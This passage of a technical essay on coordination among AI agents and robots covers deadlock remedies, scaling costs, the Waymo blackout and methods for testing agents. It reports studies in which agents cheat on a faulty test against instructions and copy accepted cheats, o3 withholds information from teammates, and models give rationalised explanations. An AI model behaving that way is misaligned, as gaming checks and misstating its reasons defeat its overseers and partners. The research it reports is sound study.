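The first term in the numerator is the average length of the shorter delay. The loss is about 40 seconds with two possible delays, 11.5 with five, 7.5 with twelve, and 11 with thirty. If ties wasted less time, fewer possible delays would be best. Each robot should draw its delay from a random-number generator with a different seed, because any preference for particular delays makes ties more likely.

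In DPBench, prompting agents to wait at random removed deadlock but produced less than half as many meals as the fixed order. The prompt only told the agents to wait sometimes, so well-chosen delays might do better.

Turn-taking spreads the waiting evenly but can be slow. GPT-5.2's agents never deadlocked when they acted one at a time, yet they ate only 0.12 meals per step. A better method makes agents take turns only when they want the same thing. In a scheme that Chandy and Misra proposed in 1984, an agent that has just eaten gives way to a neighbour that hasn't. A fork becomes "dirty" after use, and its holder must clean it and hand it over when a neighbour asks. The neighbour may keep the clean fork until it has eaten.

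In the dining philosophers problem, an arbiter is a waiter who lets only one philosopher at a time pick up forks. This prevents deadlock, but philosophers may have to wait for permission even when the forks they need are free. Robots that depend on an arbiter also need a rule for when they can't reach it.

### When messages can get lost

Announcement rounds depend on messages arriving. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the two generals problem to analyse what happens when messages may not arrive. Two generals camp on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

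General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B knows that A is waiting for the confirmation and can't tell whether it arrived, so B needs a confirmation too. The exchange never reaches a point where both can safely stop, even if the messenger gets through every time.

The proof works by removing messages. Zero messages aren't enough, because B wouldn't know about the attack. Suppose that $n$ messages aren't enough but $n+1$ are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the receiver has to attack even if that message gets lost. So $n$ messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

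What the generals lack is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If $E\varphi$ means that everyone knows $\varphi$, and $E^2\varphi$ that everyone knows $E\varphi$, then

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages can supply every level. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of shared knowledge that real systems can often achieve, such as everyone learning a fact within a fixed time.

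The robots at the corridor only need to avoid being inside it together. They don't need to act at the same moment, so a one-sided promise can keep them safe. Suppose the fleet's rule is that the higher-numbered robot, A, makes the promise. A tells B "go ahead, I'll stay out until you're through", and is bound by this as soon as it sends the message. B enters only if it receives the message, so losing the message causes a delay rather than a collision.

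A can repeat the message. If one message in ten gets lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 100,000. But repeating won't help if the channel is down, so the protocol needs a rule for when to stop. For example, A could back away from the entrance after five unanswered messages, and B could enter when it sees A leave. This is safer than having A enter after a period of silence, because B may have received the promise and be on its way in.

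The goal-assignment study also had a stopping rule that allowed one retry and then picked a winner at random. In the simulation, a single draw decided the winner for all agents. Separate robots would need a shared random number, or they could draw different winners.

### Choosing a remedy

A designer can work through these steps before the robots meet:

1. Look for a difference that both agents can observe, such as which one is closer, is carrying a load or has another route. Write a rule that uses it, and settle ties by serial number.
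2. If that rule would make the same agent wait too often, let the one that went first last time give way.
3. If the agents have no rule in common, use random waiting. Make each step long enough for one agent to notice that the other has started, and choose the number of delays to suit the cost of a tie.
4. If the best choice depends on something only one agent knows, and there is time, use announcement rounds. Have each agent name who should go first, and allow several rounds.
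5. If many agents compete for several resources at once, consider an arbiter, and decide in advance what they should do when it doesn't answer.
6. Limit the number of attempts. When the limit runs out, have one designated agent take an action that is safe whatever the other does, such as backing out. If both agents back out and try again after the same delay, they will meet at the entrance again.

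## What changes when two agents become many

When two robots block each other's way, one can usually resolve the conflict by backing out. In a warehouse with a hundred robots, the one that backs out may block a third, which is coordinating with other robots. As a group grows, it becomes harder to model other agents, exchange messages with them and pause for them, but for different reasons and at different rates.

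### More partners to model

When A reasons two layers deep about a single partner, it has one chain to follow, which is what B expects A to do. In a larger group, each link in the chain can lead to any agent except the one doing the expecting. With $n$ agents, each agent therefore has

$$(n-1)^d$$

chains of depth $d$. For two agents this is 1 at every depth. In a group of ten, A has nine partners, and each of them has expectations about nine others, including A. That makes 81 chains at depth 2 and 729 at depth 3. In a group of a hundred, there are 9,801 chains at depth 2.

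These numbers are upper limits, because A can ignore robots it won't meet and use one model for all robots that run the same software. But even shallow models can require a lot of computation when many partners are unfamiliar. Hypothetical Minds makes eight language-model calls per round while it works out one partner's strategy, so it would need 72 per round for nine unfamiliar partners.

### More messages to read

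In an announcement round, each of $n$ agents reads the announcements of the other $n-1$, for a total of $n(n-1)$ readings. Three rounds take 6 readings for two agents, 270 for ten and 29,700 for a hundred. With broadcasting, the hundred agents send only 300 transmissions, but each agent still has to read 297 announcements before it commits.

The amount of reading grows just as fast when agents speak in turn. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a language model discuss exam questions for three rounds, with each copy reading everything said so far. Two agents take six turns and read 15 earlier messages in total, counting repeats, while eight agents take 24 turns and read 276.

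More discussion didn't reliably produce better answers. When the researchers added filler to keep the text length constant, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination, and not only longer text, lowers accuracy in larger groups. The evidence is thin. They asked 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51.

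*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, suggests the same. It tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 kinds of computing task. Each agent held an equal share of the data, chose what to send and to whom, and had to submit the complete answer. The size of each share stayed fixed, so larger groups had more data to process. To separate the effect of more data from the difficulty of coordinating, the researchers also gave all the data to a single agent.

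The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In each pair, the first figure is for the single agent and the second is for the group.

| Agents in the group | Simplest tasks | Share of success lost | Hardest tasks | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% | 15% | 80.0% → 41.0% | 49% |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% | 33% | 60.0% → 9.0% | 85% |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% | 46% | 26.7% → 0% | 100% |
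| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% | 50% | 10.0% → 0% | 100% |

In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

Liu and colleagues also examined about 300 runs in detail. In 37% of them, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others. In 30% of the runs the agents disagreed about the answer, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. A designer could prevent premature answers by making agents check whose data they are still missing before they answer.

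All three models in these tests were open models from 2025, and stronger ones may lose less. The single agent could also read all the data, which isn't always possible because data may be private or too large for one agent.

### Waiting until everyone is ready

Suppose each agent pauses 5% of the time, independently of the others, and a job needs all of them at once. The chance that at least one is pausing is

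$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

If each agent independently pauses to double-check 5% of the time, and the whole group waits whenever any agent pauses, a pair is held up about 10% of the time, a group of twenty 64% and a group of a hundred more than 99%. For a group of twenty to be held up only 10% of the time, each agent could pause no more than about 0.5% of the time.

Larger groups don't always get stuck more often, however. In DPBench, ten agents deadlocked less than five.

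A cautious robot can also get stuck in a crowd even when nobody else is pausing. Suppose each person nearby has an independent 10% chance of stepping into the robot's path. The path has an 81% chance of staying clear with two people nearby, but only a 12% chance with twenty. A robot that moves only when it is at least 80% sure of a clear path will pass the two people but stop among the twenty, and it will remain there if every other path is just as crowded.

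Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem, a name Trautman and Krause introduced in 2010. They argued that predicting each person more accurately wouldn't solve it. In the example, reducing each person's chance of blocking the path from 10% to 3% still leaves only a 54% chance that the path stays clear. The calculation leaves out that people make room for one another and would do the same for the robot. The robot therefore needs to predict how people will respond to its movement. It could edge forward and watch whether they make room, but it must be able to stop if they don't.

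Agents may also be waiting for a partner that will not help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), using a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. The agents could request and send information without limit, and their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue.

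When a task needs several pieces, even a small chance of losing each one makes it much more likely that at least one will be missing. If four pieces each have a 90% chance of arriving, independently of one another, all four arrive 66% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, all four arrive only 13% of the time.

OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, answered and submitted. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's output. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. So o3 could do the tasks but often withheld information. In 39% of its recorded private reasoning, it wrote about withholding or bargaining. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled its output.

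The researchers then doubled the group to twenty agents, which doubled the program's output from about 200 tasks to 400. Relative to the program, six of the eight models did worse in the larger group than in the smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% of the program's output to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 41% to 20%, though with wide margins of error. The two weakest models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, did slightly better.

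The paper also reports a larger decline in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. Between ten and twenty agents, it fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini. However, every figure for twenty agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, and the figures for ten agents don't, so the two sets probably measure different things. The drop in output is more reliable evidence, and it was modest for most models.

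### Correcting the same error twice

Groups can also fail because every agent responds to the same error. Suppose several agents each choose a number, and the numbers have to add up to 60 but currently add up to 50. If only one agent adds 10, the group reaches its target. If two agents each add 10, the total becomes 70, so both subtract 10 and the total returns to 50. If three agents each add 10, the total becomes 80, so each subtracts 20 and the total falls to 20.

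If each of $n$ agents corrects the whole error $e$, the next error is

$$e' = e - ne = (1-n)\,e$$

If each agent corrects the full error, two agents oscillate forever, and three double the error every round. If each of $n$ agents corrects only a fraction $k$, the error is multiplied by $1-nk$ every round, so it shrinks only when $k$ is below $2/n$. With $k = 1/4$, two agents halve the error every round, but ten make it 1.5 times as large.

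In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied this problem with a game called Group Binary Search. Groups of 2 to 17 players had up to 15 rounds to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, all players received the same feedback, which in half of the games gave the exact size of the error. The researchers compared language models with people who had played the same games in an experiment published in 2011.

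The table shows the average number of rounds when players knew the size of the error and the models reasoned before answering. An unsolved game counts as 15 rounds.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

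All the groups slowed down as they grew. The two DeepSeek models did about as well as people except in the largest groups, while Gemini and Llama rarely finished in medium or large ones.

On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error each round, and the models corrected about 139%. By the formula above, a 139% correction leaves an error 39% as large in the opposite direction. The error should still shrink each round, so the average over-reaction can't explain the unsolved games by itself. The models' constant switching probably matters too, because hitting the target exactly requires most players to keep their numbers unchanged at the right moment.

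People changed their numbers less often as they got closer to the target. Some kept the same number for a whole game, and this was more common in larger groups. When players knew the size of the error, 4% did so in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones. At 19%, a group of 17 has about 14 people left to coordinate. No model kept the same number for a whole game under any of the conditions tested.

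The results show that adjusting to every piece of feedback can make a group worse at reaching its goal. They don't show how current agents would do if they could message each other, because these models date from 2025 or earlier and the game allows no communication.

### When bad behaviour spreads

An agent that learns from its partners can pick up their bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

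When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

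In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading between agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives other agents permission to cheat and shows them how to pass the test. Labeling the cheat "rejected" removes the permission, but agents can still see how it was done.

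To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest work, and no work was labelled. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none.

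The planted agent can't have directly caused most of the first 11% to cheat, because its six neighbours are only about 3% of the ordinary agents in a network. Some may have cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. However, no agent in the networks cheated on the second problem.

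Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When these agents posted messages naming the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

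A designer can reduce this risk by having each agent use a partner's behaviour to update its model of that partner's state, but not to change the criterion by which it reviews its own draft. The system can also delete rejected work from the shared record instead of labelling it as rejected.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but an unsure car may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it.

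Most crossings went well. Waymo's company post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage caused a surge of confirmation requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

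Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to greatly exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic.

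### How a small increase creates a long queue

The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time that answers took, but a simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose one help desk can give $\mu$ answers an hour and receives $\lambda$ requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and the time needed for an answer also varies randomly, the average wait before the desk turns to a request is

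$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}$$

With 30 answers an hour, the waits are as follows.

| Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 18 minutes |
| 28 | 28 minutes |
| 30 or more | Keeps growing |

At 40 requests an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. A car that sends a request after two hours has about 20 others ahead of it and waits about 40 minutes.

A small change in each car's behaviour is enough to reach that point. If each of 829 cars asked for help once every 50 hours, the desk would receive about 17 requests an hour. If a power cut made each car ask once every 20 hours, it would receive about 41. The requests would also stop being independent, because they would all have the same cause. A desk that can handle normal days may therefore fail during a power cut, when the cars need it most.

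Each question also delays the cars waiting behind the one that asks. One extra request an hour lengthens the average wait by about 17 seconds when the desk already receives 15 an hour, but by 10 minutes when it receives 27. If each car considers only its own delay, the fleet will ask too many questions. A stopped car can also block others, which may then need help.

### What the city reported

San Francisco's account is less favourable to the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire.

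Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars cleared also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The two accounts also differ on timing. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. According to SFMTA, firefighters had to move a Waymo blocking traffic at the burning substation around 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The company had suspended its service by then, but stopping new rides doesn't clear the cars already on the street.

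Both filings come from parties with an interest in the commission's new rules, and neither is an official finding. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo initially declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Outside experts also suspected that the power cut had interrupted the cars' mobile connections. That would have the same effect as a slow desk, because a car that can't reach anyone also waits.

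Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. The second change matters more because it lets one answer serve the whole fleet.

The issue was still unresolved in the summer of 2026. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had called for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

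### Reducing the number of partners

The simplest way to handle a large group is to have each agent deal with only a few others. If each of a hundred robots reads only its six nearest neighbours' announcements, three rounds take 1,800 readings, compared with 29,700 if every robot reads all the others'. This suits corridors and intersections, where most conflicts are local.

News travels more slowly in such a group. With six links per agent, a message can reach at most 6 agents after one round, 36 after two and 186 after three, so it needs at least four rounds to reach everyone in a network of 256. Local links also don't guarantee good coordination. On Silo-Bench tasks where agents mainly needed their neighbours' data, groups of ten running on GPT-OSS-120B had a success rate 70% lower than a single agent's.

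An agent can also replace its separate models of its partners with one average. A robot choosing between two corridors may need to know only how many robots are heading for each, which is two numbers however large the fleet is. But averages hide exceptions, such as one ambulance in a line of thirty vehicles. They can also cause over-correction. If fifty robots see that the left corridor is quiet and all switch to it, it becomes the crowded one. Each robot should switch only with a probability that would balance the two.

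### Giving agents different jobs

Fixed roles solve the over-correction problem. If one agent adjusts its number and all the others keep theirs, the group can correct the whole error in one round. But the group can't adjust at all if the chosen agent fails, so it needs a named replacement.

Agents can approximate this without roles by each deciding at random whether to move. If each of ten agents corrects the whole error with probability 1/10, exactly one moves 39% of the time. The group will sometimes overshoot or do nothing, but it won't keep repeating the same mistake.

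Telling language models to take roles may not be enough. Maini and colleagues added instructions to develop a consistent role and adapt to the group, but these didn't reliably help in small groups. Mixing different models didn't help either. Training had a clearer effect. They used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason, which raised its chance of doing so from almost zero to almost 100%. Versions between these extremes often solved the most games, as one would expect, since a group whose members never change their numbers can't correct an error.

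A mediator is an agent that collects everyone's reports and tells each agent what to do. For a hundred agents, this takes about 200 readings per round instead of 9,900. But the mediator has to read a hundred reports, and a queue forms, as at Waymo's help desk, if they arrive faster than it can handle them. In Silo-Bench, agents sometimes made one agent the leader without being told to. Liu and colleagues report that this hurt performance on the hardest tasks because the leader had too much data to process. A mediator therefore works best when it needs only a short report from each agent.

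### Giving messages a type

In typed group deliberation, each message carries a label such as proposal, objection, evidence or question, and rules determine what each type can do. For example, the rules might let an objection, but not a comment, reopen a decision. The labels also let agents read selectively. Suppose each of a hundred robots sends one message, and these include one proposal and five objections. If everyone reads only those six messages, the round takes 594 readings instead of 9,900. The rules can also require an answer to every objection before anyone commits, which would guard against the early submissions in Silo-Bench.

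Labels work only if agents act on them, and in Vaid's experiments many agents copied work labelled as rejected. Where a message appeared also mattered. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but a note placed above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference. Software should therefore enforce the important rules, for instance by blocking a commitment while an objection remains unanswered. Such a rule lets one agent that keeps objecting hold up the whole group, so objections need a time limit.

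### Sharing how a decision would change

The Ripple Effect Protocol has agents share more than their decisions. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, have each agent add a "sensitivity", a short statement of how its decision would change if conditions changed. A shop might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. In each round, an agent

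1. receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities;
2. makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity;
3. combines the neighbours' sensitivities, by a formula or with a language model, into a few shared values such as a target stock level;
4. uses those values in its next decision.

If the group needs a single answer, such as a meeting time, the protocol can take the median of all the agents' values.

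In principle, this information can prevent over-correction. Suppose three suppliers learn of a shortage of 60 units, and each would normally cover all of it. If they see only each other's decisions, they discover the problem after they have ordered 180 units. If each first says that it would order one unit for every unit missing, they can see that their orders would total three times the shortage and order 20 units each instead.

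Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol on the beer game, a supply-chain exercise. Each agent sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, and deliveries take time, so a small change in demand can cause larger and larger swings further up the chain. The researchers doubled customer demand in the fourth round. Agents that shared their decisions and reasons had total costs of $7,300, while those using the protocol had costs of $4,251, which is 42% less. The chain stabilised within three to four rounds with the protocol and took more than ten without it.

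A fishing game is a harder test because the agents' interests conflict. Five to eight agents decide where to send their boats, and each gains by catching more, but together they can exhaust the fish. Under the protocol, they work toward shared sustainable quotas. Across this game, the beer game and a task about choosing a film showing, the researchers report improvements of 41–100% over ordinary messages.

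The protocol's designers ran these tests themselves on a single small model from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, with three to five trials per set-up and at most 20 agents per group. A separate test with up to 200 agents measured how long coordination took, but not whether the decisions stayed good at that size. The fishing game also gives agents a reason to misstate their sensitivities. A fleet that says it would cut its catch sharply if stocks fell can persuade others to fish less now, and nobody can check the promise until stocks fall.

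## Testing whether an agent responds to the other's state

A robot that stops at the corridor entrance, lets its partner through and then drives on may be responding to the partner, or it may stop at every entrance. Whoever approves the finished robot can find out which by running the five tests below in order. If the robot fails the first, the others are hardly worth running.

### Change only the partner's state

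The tester puts A in the same starting position many times and varies one fact about B, such as whether it is approaching or parked. If A waits in 90 of 100 runs when B is approaching and in 12 of 100 when B is parked, B's state clearly affects what A does. The tester should also vary an irrelevant detail, such as B's colour, and check that A's behaviour stays the same.

Language-model agents vary from run to run, so the tester needs to know how often the action changes when the inputs stay the same. An agent that enters with a probability of 0.85 will act differently in two identical runs about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15).

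Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TriEx*. Six language models played poker and kept a profile of each opponent, which scored traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1. The researchers changed one score, for example from 0.5 to 0.92 or 0.08, and left the rest of the prompt alone. When they changed the aggressiveness score, the models' actions differed from the original ones in 25.3% of decisions on average, compared with 24.6% when they reran the same decisions with no change.

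Wang and colleagues argue that the edits still had an effect, because the actions were 89% consistent with the expected direction. But raising the score sometimes had the same effect as lowering it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up its hand about 5 percentage points less often whether the score was raised or lowered, and Qwen3-32B did so 3 to 4 points less often. A clearer test would directly compare runs with a high score to runs with a low score.

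Editing the stored profile tests whether A's decisions use its partner model, while moving the real B tests every step from the sensor to the action. If A responds to an edited profile but not to the real B, the fault is probably in how A observes B.

### Remove one part at a time

Next, the tester runs A without its partner model, then without its pause, then without its review. If removing a part makes no difference, the designer may not need it, unless another part does the same job. For example, if the pause and the partner model each prevent most collisions, removing either one changes little, but removing both causes many collisions. The tester can find such overlaps by running all eight combinations of the three parts, as Szlatincsán and colleagues did with their three features.

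Removing one part of an agent can also change something else. For instance, deleting an instruction to predict the partner's move shortens the prompt, so the tester should replace the instruction with an unrelated one of the same length.

### Replace the review with an irrelevant delay

A review may help simply because it takes time, since B may clear the corridor while A is reviewing. To check for this, the tester replaces the review with an equally long delay in which A does something irrelevant. A timer is enough for a conventional program. A language model should write about as many tokens as in the review, but on an unrelated subject, such as the colour of the floor, so that the amount of computation also matches. Holding B still during both the review and the delay shows how much of the benefit came from B's movement.

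A long review may contain less deliberation than its length suggests. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, so in about half of the decisions, the second half of the reasoning did not change the move.

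The researchers also gave the model reasoning from a different decision, and its choice followed that reasoning. The maze had no partner, but a tester can adapt the method by giving A a review written for a different state of B. If A's action stays the same, the review's content isn't controlling it.

### Change the partners

An agent that does well with a copy of itself may depend on habits that only the copy shares. The tester needs at least four kinds of partner:

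- a familiar one, such as a robot from the same fleet;
- a stranger, running a program that A's designers have never seen;
- a careless one, which sometimes fails to notice A or stops for no reason;
- an exploiter, which has learned that A gives way and always pushes in.

With an exploiter, the tester should check how much A loses and whether it ever stops giving way.

Partners that react to the agent can be much harder than partners with fixed habits. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured performance by regret, which is how much less an agent earns than it would have earned by always making the best reply to its partner:

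$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward of the best possible player. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, random play has a regret of about 1 per round against a partner that always makes the same move. A 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.07 with such partners, but 0.91 with partners whose moves depended on the model's. A simple learning program without a language model had regrets of 0.08 and 0.22 with the same two groups.

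### Change the size of the group

Finally, the tester adds agents until there are as many as the site will hold. The number of corridors should grow in proportion, or crowding alone could explain a decline.

The tester should also record how much computation each agent needs. Yuan and colleagues found that, in teams of two to five, agents using any of three prediction methods named every other agent at every step, so computation grew with team size. When agents had to choose different targets, seeing each other's earlier moves didn't improve the predictions.

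A larger group can also score better simply because more agents have to make the same choice to cause a failure. In DPBench, this is part of why deadlock became rarer as groups grew.

### What to record

The tester should report six measures together:

- Task success, counted in finished work, such as deliveries made on time.
- The partner's outcome, separately from the team's. In the household study by Szlatincsán and colleagues, the robot usually finished its share first and the simulated human kept working, which a team average would hide.
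- Delay, including time spent thinking and exchanging messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a measure of time to success that leaves out planning and negotiation. For an agent that pauses, that would omit the main cost.
- Standstills, including livelock.
- Fairness, such as how often each agent goes first, read alongside task success.
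- Agreement between stated and actual actions, or how often the agent does what it announced.

### A sample results table

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row stands for 1,000 simulated meetings at the corridor.

| A's design and partner | A's jobs on time | A's delay | B's delay | Standstills | A goes first | A does what it announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, same fleet | 95% | 6 s | 6 s | 2% | 50% | 96% |
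| No partner model | 84% | 11 s | 12 s | 9% | 51% | 95% |
| No pause | 87% | 9 s | 11 s | 7% | 55% | 88% |
| No review | 88% | 9 s | 10 s | 6% | 52% | 93% |
| Irrelevant delay instead of review | 93% | 7 s | 7 s | 3% | 50% | 94% |
| Full design, stranger | 90% | 9 s | 8 s | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| Full design, careless partner | 91% | 10 s | 6 s | 3% | 41% | 95% |
| Full design, exploiter | 79% | 25 s | 1 s | 1% | 4% | 97% |
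| Full design, group of 20 | 62% | 40 s | 38 s | 21% | 50% | 90% |

A finishes 95% of its jobs on time with the review and 88% without it, so the review seems to add 7 percentage points. But replacing the review with an irrelevant delay gives 93%, so the content of the review accounts for only about 2 of those points. With 1,000 meetings per row, the 95% margin of error on that difference is also about 2 points, so the content may contribute nothing. Running 4,000 meetings per row would halve the margin. If the difference then disappeared, the designer could replace the review with a simple delay.

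Against the exploiter, A hardly ever goes first, and its delay has quadrupled. That row also has the fewest standstills, so a tester who looked only at that column would mistake it for the best result in the table. A tester could reasonably approve this robot for pairs from its own fleet, but not for a sidewalk shared with competitors or a warehouse with twenty robots.

### Correct answers and wrong actions

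Asking an agent about its partner is quicker than running these tests, but an agent can talk about its partner without using what it says to decide what to do. The household planners, for example, mentioned their partners more when they had to make predictions, but usually completed fewer tasks.

An agent's explanations are also less reliable when its decisions are harder. In the poker games, a language-model judge classed 31% of the models' explanations as rationalisations before any shared cards were dealt, and 61% after the first ones appeared. A stricter program that flagged only clear contradictions and omissions found the same trend, with rates of 15% and 27%.

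Answers to direct questions can mislead too. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests explicit theory of mind (recognising what someone believes) separately from applied theory of mind (using that belief to predict or judge what they do). For example, a story might say that the milk in a closed carton has gone sour and that Ana takes the carton to the checkout. The explicit question is whether Ana knows the milk is sour. The applied questions are whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether her behaviour is reasonable.

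Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave this test to three open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the explicit questions correctly, but 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about judgment. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored well below that on behaviour and judgment because it usually chose the answer that would be right if the character knew the hidden fact. Its overall score of 51.5% does not show either the near-perfect result or the failures.

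Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, so an agent may do better if its designer repeats the partner's state in the prompt just before each decision. Other remedies had mixed results, with answered examples raising the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowering the judgment score to 14.0%.

The gap between explicit and applied scores depends on the test. In this study, it ranged from 21 to 72 points on *SimpleToM* but was at most 8.5 points on another benchmark. On a third, one model scored higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

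*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the gap between knowing what a partner knows and acting on it, in simulated homes where agents had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, seven models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew, but completed only 3–8% of the tasks per attempt. No model completed any task in all three attempts.

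The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had full information, to rule out failures caused by a general lack of skill. They also examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to mistakes about who knew or could do what. In one failure, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

The success rate on the hard tasks is near zero partly because the researchers generated them mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. A model can therefore be better at acting than at answering questions, or the reverse.

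### The case against theory-of-mind benchmarks

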